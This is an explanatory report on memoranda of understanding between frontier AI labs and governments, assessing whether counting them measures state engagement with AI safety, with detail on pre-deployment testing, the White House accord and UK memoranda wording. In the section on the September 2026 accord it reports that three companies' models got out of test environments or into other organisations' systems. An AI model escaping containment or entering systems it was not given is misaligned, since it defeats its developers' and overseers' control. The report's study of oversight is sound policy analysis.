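# Memoranda of understanding between frontier AI labs and governments as a measure of state engagement with AI safety

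## What these memoranda are and what an indicator has to do

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, normally without legal force. Since 2024 several governments have signed them with frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some give a state body access to models that a lab has not yet released. Others are mostly about bringing a lab's products into government offices or its investment into the country, and many do both. Governments like to announce these memoranda, so they are easy to count, but because their purposes differ, the total may not be a good measure of how seriously a state takes the risks of advanced AI.

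Governments usually assign the safety work to an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK launched the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which has the new name as its title, lists setting up voluntary agreements with developers among the center's tasks, but lists no power to demand models from them.

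The institutes most want labs to allow pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards before its public release. Evaluators might check whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators learn little about whether it could have carried it out. Where no law compels a lab to cooperate, outsiders can run this kind of test only if the lab agrees.

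### What "not legally binding" leaves open

Most of these documents are what lawyers call political commitments. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, defines an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. An agreement governed by international law is a treaty, and one governed by national law is normally a contract. If no law governs it and its force is only political or moral, it is a political commitment. Hollis wrote mainly for states dealing with other states. A company cannot ordinarily conclude a treaty, so in practice a government and a lab choose between a contract and a political commitment.

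Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not settle whether it is legally binding. The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs says in *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that the United States has signed memoranda of understanding that it considers binding. English law tends not to treat them as binding. According to *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, the University of Cambridge's guidance for its staff, a memorandum creates no legal obligations unless its text expressly provides for them.

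Drafters therefore use vocabulary to signal whether a document is meant to be binding. The treaty lawyer Hill (2024), in *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, recommends "will" and "participants" in place of the treaty terms "shall" and "parties". The American office advises against "will", which it considers confusing. Memoranda with labs follow these conventions loosely. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) calls the two sides "parties", which Hill lists as treaty language. This slip matters little because the drafters also included an express disclaimer.

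The wording of that disclaimer comes from the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which ends with the statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The first two phrases mean that neither side can sue the other for failing to do what the memorandum describes, and that either can stop. The last phrase means that any contract between the two parties remains enforceable on its own terms, whatever the memorandum contains.

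The Google DeepMind text states this most fully. Its disclaimer covers future binding agreements as well as existing ones. The memorandum creates no financial commitments, gives the company neither advantage nor disadvantage in later competitions for government work, and bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic has similar terms. It is a "statement of intent", confers no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and allows separate arrangements for particular projects.

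Commercial work does develop alongside these memoranda. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had signed the memorandum with Anthropic, later selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. Any duties the project carries cannot come from the memorandum itself, and someone who reads only the memorandum cannot tell what they are.

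The disclaimer also leaves reputational consequences in place. Hollis advises states to honour their political commitments and to assume that others will expect them to. The same reasoning should apply to a lab that promises a minister access to its models and then withholds it. Hollis adds that a political commitment can become legally relevant later, for example if a legislature copies it into a statute or someone uses it to interpret a contract, though in most cases a state first has to decide to give it that role.

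A company suffers for breaking a promise only if people can recognise that it has done so. Google DeepMind undertook to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the institute's staff, at least, would notice if the access never came. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is much softer, since cooperation on risks "may include" an expansion of an existing partnership. It is hard to think of anything OpenAI could do, or fail to do, that would breach that sentence. For holding companies to their word, this difference in wording probably matters more than the fact that neither memorandum has legal force.

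### Why sign a memorandum at all

Governments and labs usually choose a memorandum over a contract or a law because it is faster. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on international technology governance, finds that non-binding instruments are quicker to adopt than binding rules, easier to adapt as the technology changes, and better at attracting participants because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The summary concerns arrangements among many countries, but these points also apply to agreements between a government and a lab. A contract needs a price and a list of deliverables, and the government usually has to let other suppliers compete for it, while a law has to pass through a legislature. Testing methods also change from one AI model to the next, which is a fair reason not to fix them in statute, and NIST stresses that it drafted its 2026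 agreements with labs to be flexible.

Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* offers a less kind explanation. It argues that politicians like memoranda because they can make an important-sounding announcement without having to procure or deliver anything, and that big companies like them because closeness to government frightens off competitors. The piece was about a memorandum between two states, but the criticism applies easily to documents that a company signs itself, and the clauses disclaiming any advantage in procurement read like an attempt to answer it in advance. Labs are open about at least part of their interest. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offered the UK agreement as "a blueprint for other countries" when they announced it in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*.

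These explanations are compatible. An official may want early access to a dangerous model and know that a voluntary arrangement is the fastest way to get it, while the minister wants publicity.

### From Bletchley to the first bilateral agreements

The bilateral memoranda grew out of a looser arrangement made at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government, as host, issued a chair's statement on testing at the end of the summit on 2 November 2023. *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing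 capacity and to share results with each other where they could do so safely.

The statement has no signature block, and no company commits to hand over any particular model by any date. Hollis would require an agreement to include a shared expectation about what the participants will do, not just an agreed view, and the company side of the statement is a borderline case by that standard. Accounts of the statement also varied slightly in whom they listed as participants. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a "landmark new agreement" and leaves out xAI.

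The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented it as something firmer. In the government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he spoke of "a historic agreement" under which companies would no longer mark their own homework. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was more cautious in the same release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The new UK institute also had a narrower job than Sunak's remark might suggest. Pinsent Masons reported at the time that the government did not intend the institute to declare any system safe or to take responsibility for release decisions.

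Within months, there was a dispute over what the labs had promised. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI policy, records that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarising reporting by Politico, later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had done so. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". This is a second-hand account of a largely confidential process, and it may be wrong about individual companies. The chair's statement contains no terms that an outsider could use to check the account.

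Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute carried on with work that did not depend on early access to models. Its *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, records more than 30 technical researchers and describes a round of tests from April on models that were already public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous behaviour.

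The US institute announced the first bilateral agreements, memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each sets up a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They were no more binding than the Bletchley statement, but each was between a named company and a named agency and specified what the company would provide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described an increasing push at the time to regulate the catastrophic risks of AI, including a contested bill in California.

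### Testing, adoption and mixed agreements

Later documents vary so much that the word "memorandum" covers quite different dealings. What separates them is their main object.

| Type | Main object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | Government access to models for evaluation and research | The US institute's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 |
| Adoption agreement | Use of a company's products, or its investment, in a country | DSIT's memorandum with NVIDIA on AI in telecommunications, June 2025 |
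| Mixed memorandum | Adoption or investment together with safety work | DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic, February 2025 |

The middle example, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), is meant to speed up the use of AI in communications networks. That aim makes it a clear example of its type, but NVIDIA makes chips and is not a frontier lab.

Memoranda that mix safety with other subjects are the hardest to classify, because the mix varies widely. Anthropic's agreement with the UK begins with AI tools for public services and later continues a research collaboration with the safety institute. OpenAI's is mostly about adoption and infrastructure, with a short section on exchanging technical information. Someone counting safety agreements could reasonably include both documents or only Anthropic's.

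Governments also sign memoranda on AI safety with each other, as Australia and the UK did in May 2026 to link their institutes. These belong in a separate count because no lab makes commitments under them.

### What an indicator has to do

State engagement with AI safety means what a state itself does to understand and reduce risks from advanced AI. It consists of the money and staff a government puts into a body such as UK AISI, the tests those staff carry out, the decisions officials make differently because of the results (for instance, holding back a model from government use), and the legal duties the state imposes on labs. UK AISI's 30-odd researchers in May 2024 were a small but real commitment. A memorandum is a statement that some of these actions may follow, rather than one of the actions itself, so its value as evidence depends on how often they do.

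Using these memoranda to measure state engagement with AI safety makes them an indicator, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. An indicator's validity is how well it tracks what it is meant to stand for. Its predictive validity is how well its current value forecasts a later outcome.

Suppose someone judges cities' emissions policies by counting the climate pledges their mayors have signed. In an invented example, 50 of 100 cities have a serious policy, and 45 of those sign a pledge that places no burden on signatories, as do 40 of the others. Serious cities then make up 53 per cent of signatories, compared with 50 per cent of all cities, so a signature is very weak evidence of a serious policy. If the pledge instead requires an independent audit of emissions every year, and 40 serious cities sign but only 5 of the others, the serious share of signatories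 rises to 89 per cent. A signature is informative to the extent that those who don't mean it decline to sign. This is a problem for memoranda of understanding, which are attractive, according to K4DD, partly because non-compliance carries no built-in penalty.

Predictive validity needs a different check, which is to record cities' pledges in one year and their emissions ten years later, and see whether the cities that signed more pledges cut their emissions more. Even if the pledges predicted the cuts, that would not show that they caused them, since a rich city with green voters might both sign and cut. An indicator can also pass one of these checks and fail the other. A pledge may accurately reflect a city's policy today but fail to predict its later emissions if a new mayor dismisses the staff.

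AI memoranda are already easy to misread. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026), an entry in a technology policy database, lists the voluntary American agreements of May 2026 under the heading "Testing requirement". Counting entries under that heading would credit the United States with a requirement that these agreements do not contain. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reports both that the UK government had signed an agreement with Anthropic and that it had significantly changed its approach to AI safety. A simple count of agreements would show only an increase in UK engagement that week.

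The agreements signed by the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Rwanda raise two questions. When a government signs one more memorandum with a lab, how much should an observer revise their view of what that state is doing about AI risk? And does the signature help to forecast whether the state will regulate, whether the lab will behave more safely, and whether there will be any follow-through, meaning things the parties demonstrably do under the agreement after signing it?

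## Testing agreements and the White House accord in the United States

The United States signed the first bilateral testing agreements and has kept adding to them. By May 2026 its testing institute had agreements with five labs, and in September the president and six companies signed a joint safety pledge. A count of signatures alone would show American engagement rising steadily, but it would miss that the institute lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations over the same period. When the government took its most drastic step against a lab, pulling two of Anthropic's models off the market, it relied on export controls.

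### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2024

According to NIST, the memoranda of August 2024 provide for access to models and for joint research on how to evaluate their capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

The feedback is the step at which testing could make a model safer, because the company decides what to change after the evaluators report their findings. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the institute had not published the agreements, and that its press release neither named consequences for a company that ignored the results nor defined what kind of finding would call for action. If evaluators found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it was unclear whether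 the company would have to delay the release or take any other action.

Haven also noted that the companies had no duty to disclose safety problems publicly. She expected the institute to share its evaluation tools and results anyway, since NIST has a long tradition of public reporting. The two sides also needed a secure way to share a model that is both a trade secret and a possible security risk, and the companies had to fit testing into their release schedules. Dialogue between evaluators and developers would make the tests more thorough, but it would take more of both sides' time.

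The earlier British arrangement gave some reason to expect cooperation. Haven writes that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their pledge to the UK institute, though it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before release. The AI Safety Newsletter's account of that arrangement is less favorable to the labs.

### Five labs by May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute, now called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST disclosed at the same time that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's policy programme of July 2025.

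NIST did not explain what had changed, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 it wrote about safe and trustworthy AI and cooperation with the UK institute. In 2026 it wrote mostly about national security, said the agreements would help the government understand the state of international AI competition, and did not mention the UK. It also referred to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that companies still decide how to respond to a bad test result.

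The announced terms describe a more developed testing operation than the one of 2024. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This is useful because some of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. An evaluator checking whether a model's advice on a weapon design is correct may have to compare it with classified material on a network cleared for the purpose, which makes the results hard to publish.

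By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is the best evidence that the American agreements led to actual testing. If all the evaluations took place after August 2024, they come to about two a month, which is respectable for a center with a budget of $10 million a year. But NIST did not break the number down by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release. It also published the figure on the day it announced the three new agreements, so the labs that signed them can have contributed to it only if they were already cooperating informally. The total is good evidence that testing happened, but it does not show whether five agreements produce more testing than two.

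Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab now took part, which is true only if one leaves out Meta. It also noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed. An administration that lost interest could presumably close the center, leaving the labs with agreements with a defunct body.

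Fear of a mandatory review may have given the companies a reason to accept a voluntary one that spring, whatever they thought of testing. A day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The timing alone is weak evidence, though, because negotiations with three companies must have begun well before those reports.

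NIST announced all five agreements in press releases, but the texts do not appear to be public. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has to hand over every major model or may choose which ones, how long before release it has to do so, or how either side can withdraw. Researchers therefore cannot grade the American agreements by the strength of their commitments. The British and Australian governments posted their memoranda, so anyone can judge how firm Google DeepMind's promise to give UK AISI access is.

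### Anthropic's agreement during its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement while other parts of the government were trying to remove its products. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. The label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". The case was still unresolved in June.

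The hostility also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become the center's director in April. The administration pushed him out after four days. According to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

On 12 June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Accounts of the motive differ. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, cites the news agency UPI and ties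 the controls to the quarrel with the Pentagon. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, treats them as part of the response to Mythos's hacking abilities. The Center, a left-leaning think tank very critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

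The testing relationship seems to have survived the dispute. In August, Financial Express still listed Anthropic among the companies that CAISI works with, and Anthropic was at the White House for a briefing on model testing. NIST's totals do not show how much Anthropic's models were tested during the worst of the dispute.

This arguably counts in the agreement's favour, since the government kept a technical channel open to a company it was fighting in court, and people on both sides evidently thought the channel worth keeping. But the same facts make the agreement less useful as an indicator. It was in force when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and when the Commerce Department withdrew the company's models, and no one could have predicted either action from it. A tally of agreements would list this one under "the United States", but it describes relations between Anthropic and one small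 center, and the rest of the government can treat the same lab quite differently.

### The center behind the signatures

The center's name changes are probably the least important part of its recent history, though the most visible. Lutnick presented the first, in June 2025, as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. These changes reveal something about the administration's priorities, but Tom's Hardware found that the center's core work of testing models for risks involving cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons was largely the same as before.

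The second renaming, to CAISSI, followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the same round of renaming. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, so there is no reason to think it altered the testing agreements.

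The turnover in the center's leadership is more worrying. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over from Burns in April and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads the office that oversees the center, became acting director while keeping that job. The center still had no permanent head in November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

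By then the center had also stopped publishing its research, including its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press reports that in August Congress started asking why. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had by that time urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Published evaluations were the easiest way for outsiders to see whether the agreements led to anything. Without them, the evidence of follow-through is limited to what NIST or the labs choose to announce, such as the total from May. The existence of five agreements doesn't show whether the center is testing more models than ever in classified settings or doing very little.

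Meanwhile, control of the center was moving towards the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move from the center's offices to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

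The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked people at the center to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right, since an official who sees a bad test result early can quickly act on it or suppress it. Because the agreements are unpublished, it is also unclear whether the labs consented to their results going to the White House.

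### A testing framework that the government will not publish

The administration has created a second route for seeing models before release, and CAISI does not run it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing how good advanced models are at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the design. According to a law firm's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), NIST had only a consulting role, although its center, CAISI, had signed all the agreements with the labs.

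A developer that wants to take part submits a model, and the agencies measure its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The NSA's director then decides whether the model crosses the threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps the developer choose these organisations, which receive the model early partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had a 90-day window, and one unsigned draft would have made the whole process mandatory. The final order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

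A White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Three days later, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the framework, and that it would probably set the terms of government access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that it would mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, much of it would be familiar to the labs that work with CAISI.

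Attempts to get the framework's text have so far failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the request also covered the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, and the group sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement that month. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to hand over key documents despite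 the agreement.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. That reasoning applies less clearly to the rules on who can take part or how the government protects a company's secrets. Firms that missed the briefing may not opt in because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

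The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside expert checks the standard or the decisions. It proposes involving government-sponsored research centers such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which do not depend on money from the labs, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Involving these centers would take time, but they already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

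For other governments, the biggest unknown may be whether the framework stops a lab from sharing a covered model with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the points still unclear in mid-October. If the framework does stop such sharing, the access that Google DeepMind promised to UK AISI would depend partly on officials in Washington, and someone who read only the British memorandum would not know this.

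Critics question how voluntary the framework is. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it a licensing system in all but name, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime". Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would launch GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The broad release followed in July, after what Axios described as a green light from the administration.

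These are only two cases, and OpenAI did agree to the request. But it agreed just after the government had removed a competitor's products from the market, and a lab deciding in August whether to join the framework would have remembered both episodes. Calling an American agreement "voluntary" may therefore understate the pressure on a company to cooperate.

Both episodes count as state engagement in a strong sense, whatever the officials' motives, because officials changed when and to whom a company released a model. Neither would add to a count of memoranda. Any terms companies may have since signed under the framework are secret, so the count would miss those too. In the summer of 2026 the United States was intervening much more than its published agreements suggest, through channels that outsiders could barely see. Judging by those agreements alone, a reader would conclude that it tested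 models and left the rest to the labs.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a public document, and a short one. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits to four layers of control:

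1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
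3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that at some point "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

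A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can hire its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The Associated Press observes that labs can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, which weakens this arrangement.

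For two months the accord had no timetable, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to a White House announcement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, and by the same date the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *EUA* (2026), an account of the announcement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco.

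The dates make the accord easier to check. In January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The quality of the audits will be harder to check, because the companies are developing the standards themselves and an auditor can confirm that a control works as intended even if its aim was modest. The promise about the board committee is also looser than the others, since it commits companies only to aim for a meeting.

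### Whether a joint pledge belongs in the count

There is a reasonable case for counting the accord along with the testing agreements. The president signed it in person, and the companies made fairly specific commitments. It fits Hollis's definition of an agreement better than the Bletchley statement does, because the signatories clearly share an expectation about what the companies will do. The government also followed up with a meeting and deadlines.

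The government gains very little from the accord. A testing agreement lets state evaluators examine a model, which requires the state to have staff, secure computers and some idea of what to look for. Under the accord's four points, a company checks its own work, pays an outsider to check it again and informs its own directors, so a government with no testing institute could sign the same document.

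The signatories differ as well:

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not a signatory |
| Meta | Not among the five | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not among the five | Signed |

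Adding the two columns would count Meta's promise to hire an auditor the same as Microsoft's agreement to let the government test its unreleased models. The total would also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to count the accord. The United States would go from five agreements to six if the accord counts as one document, or to eleven if it counts once for each company, but CAISI would not have tested any more models in either case.

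The accord may even signal less state engagement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards a light approach at a time of growing calls for regulation. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have left if the labs set up their own evaluations and hired their own evaluators. If self-policing replaces state oversight, counting the accord would raise the indicator while state engagement falls.

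A joint pledge is therefore better listed separately, with the Bletchley statement and the voluntary commitments that labs made to the Biden White House in 2023. The meeting of 3 December is better evidence of state engagement than the signing ceremony, because officials used it to get dates from the companies. It would be stronger evidence if officials also checked whether the companies met those dates.

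## Three memoranda from one UK department

Unlike the American testing agreements, the British memoranda are public in full. DSIT signed with Anthropic in February 2025, with OpenAI in July and with Google DeepMind in December. The technology secretary signed on behalf of the department, which promotes AI in public services and also houses UK AISI, whereas in the United States the testing center signs for itself. All three are mixed memoranda in which UK AISI's work is one item among several.

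| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI |
| Information exchange | Continued research with UK AISI; possible use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | "Enhanced" exchange on capabilities, economic effects and signs of accelerating progress |
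| Public services | AI tools to help citizens find government information and services online | Uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | A possible "Gemini for Government"; a Gemini version based on England's national curriculum |
| Infrastructure | Exploring how to secure the AI supply chain and future infrastructure | Exploring data centres and research facilities | Support for automated laboratories |
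| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Procurement | No effect on later decisions | No effect on later decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in later competitions; no financial commitments |

Google DeepMind's column looks the strongest on safety, and it probably is. How much stronger depends on the verbs.

### "Will continue", "may include" and "providing"

Under the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, DSIT and the company "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. If Anthropic ended the collaboration, the institute would know that the company had broken this commitment. But the memorandum does not describe the existing collaboration, so it does not establish how much the commitment requires. The same wording would apply if Anthropic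 had been giving the institute every new model a month early or only speaking to it by phone once a quarter.

The safety section of the UK government's memorandum with OpenAI starts with a fairly plain commitment that the two sides "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks" and to mitigate those risks. Everything specific, such as the new information programme and joint work on safeguards, follows the words "may include". The drafters hedged the commercial parts in the same way, listing OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has picked out for data centres, as something the work "may include". The two sides committed themselves to very little on either safety or business, so the soft wording is poor evidence that they cared less about safety.

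The government's publicity was firmer than the document. *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, the UK government's press release for the signing, says the agreement "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute. OpenAI (2025) more accurately described the same passage as part of a set of "non-binding commitments to explore". A researcher who graded the agreement from the press release would rate it too highly.

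Google DeepMind makes the only promise of model access in the three documents. The promise is part of a sentence mainly about research. The UK government's text says the two sides will jointly study AI risks and how society can withstand them, with the company "providing AISI with priority technical access" to its most advanced models. This wording specifies what the company will provide, with no condition or "may".

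The memorandum does not, however, define "priority", which could mean access before other outside testers, access to more of the system, or simply a quick reply to emails. It does not list any models or state that access comes before release. Because the clause is in a sentence on research, it could be read as access for joint studies rather than for pre-deployment evaluation. The memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, issued the day the memorandum was published, acknowledges that the details of this access were missing and says that DSIT and the company would now work together to determine them.

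The clause on information exchange deserves more attention than it has had. Google DeepMind agreed to share indicators of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. Testing a finished model may tell a government little about how soon the next one will arrive. Labs hold some of the best evidence on that, such as how much of their own research AI now does. If Google DeepMind shares this kind of information, the clause could be as useful to officials as access to its models.

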